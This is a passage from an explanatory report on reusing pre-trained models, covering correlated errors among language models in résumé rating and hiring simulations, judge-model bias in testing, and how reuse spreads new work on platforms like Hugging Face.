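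Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The differences between the models' ratings and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 for typical models from different companies. If that figure is right, averaging several models helps much less than the argument for shared systems assumes. For *k* models with equally large errors and a correlation of *r* between them, averaging multiplies the typical error by

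√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*).

Using ten models reduces the error by 68% if their errors are independent, but by 17% if their errors correlate at *r* = 0.65. The true correlation may be lower, because any mistake in the human rating affects both models' measured errors.

In a simulation with these models, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers picked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job. Using different models still gave far more people an interview than using one model for all employers, which would leave 75% without one.

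Sharing a model had better results in a second simulation, in which each employer had one job to fill. Successful applicants got jobs they liked more when all employers used the same model, because the top-ranked people received several offers and could choose. But employers hired fewer of the best applicants than when they used different models.

Correlated errors also affect testing. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. Developers who check one model with another, as in some of the projects described earlier, should compare a sample of the judge's decisions with answers that people have verified.

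### New work that reuse makes possible

Reuse can also let more people try new things and help little-used approaches spread. Many teams can't afford to train a large model, so without reuse they would have no design at all. Longpre and colleagues report that after the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, online communities and unaffiliated people began to adapt it, and downloads became much less concentrated. Models of its type grew from under 1% of downloads to 20% within about a year.

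Hugging Face reports that it grew to 13 million users in 2025 and that more of them were creating their own models, datasets and applications instead of only using existing ones. About half of the models on the hub have fewer than 200 downloads. Many of these are probably abandoned experiments or near copies, but experiments that need few resources also let a small team find out whether an idea works.

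Reuse can also free time for new ideas. In the 100 days it would take to build the parcel detector from scratch, a team could adapt models for two quite different designs, at 35 days each, and have 30 days left. The company studies described earlier found that many developers worked faster because of reuse, but they didn't record how the developers spent the time they saved.

There is fairly good evidence that examples and shared code narrow a group's search, though the groups in those studies often got better results. The evidence about whole fields is weaker, because download counts don't measure ideas. There is good evidence that models make many of the same errors, but less evidence of how much reuse contributes to this. Researchers could test the effect on teams directly by giving two sets of teams the same product to design and the same amount of time, and letting only one set use pre-trained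 models. Independent judges could then rate the variety, originality and quality of everything the teams tried, including designs they dropped.
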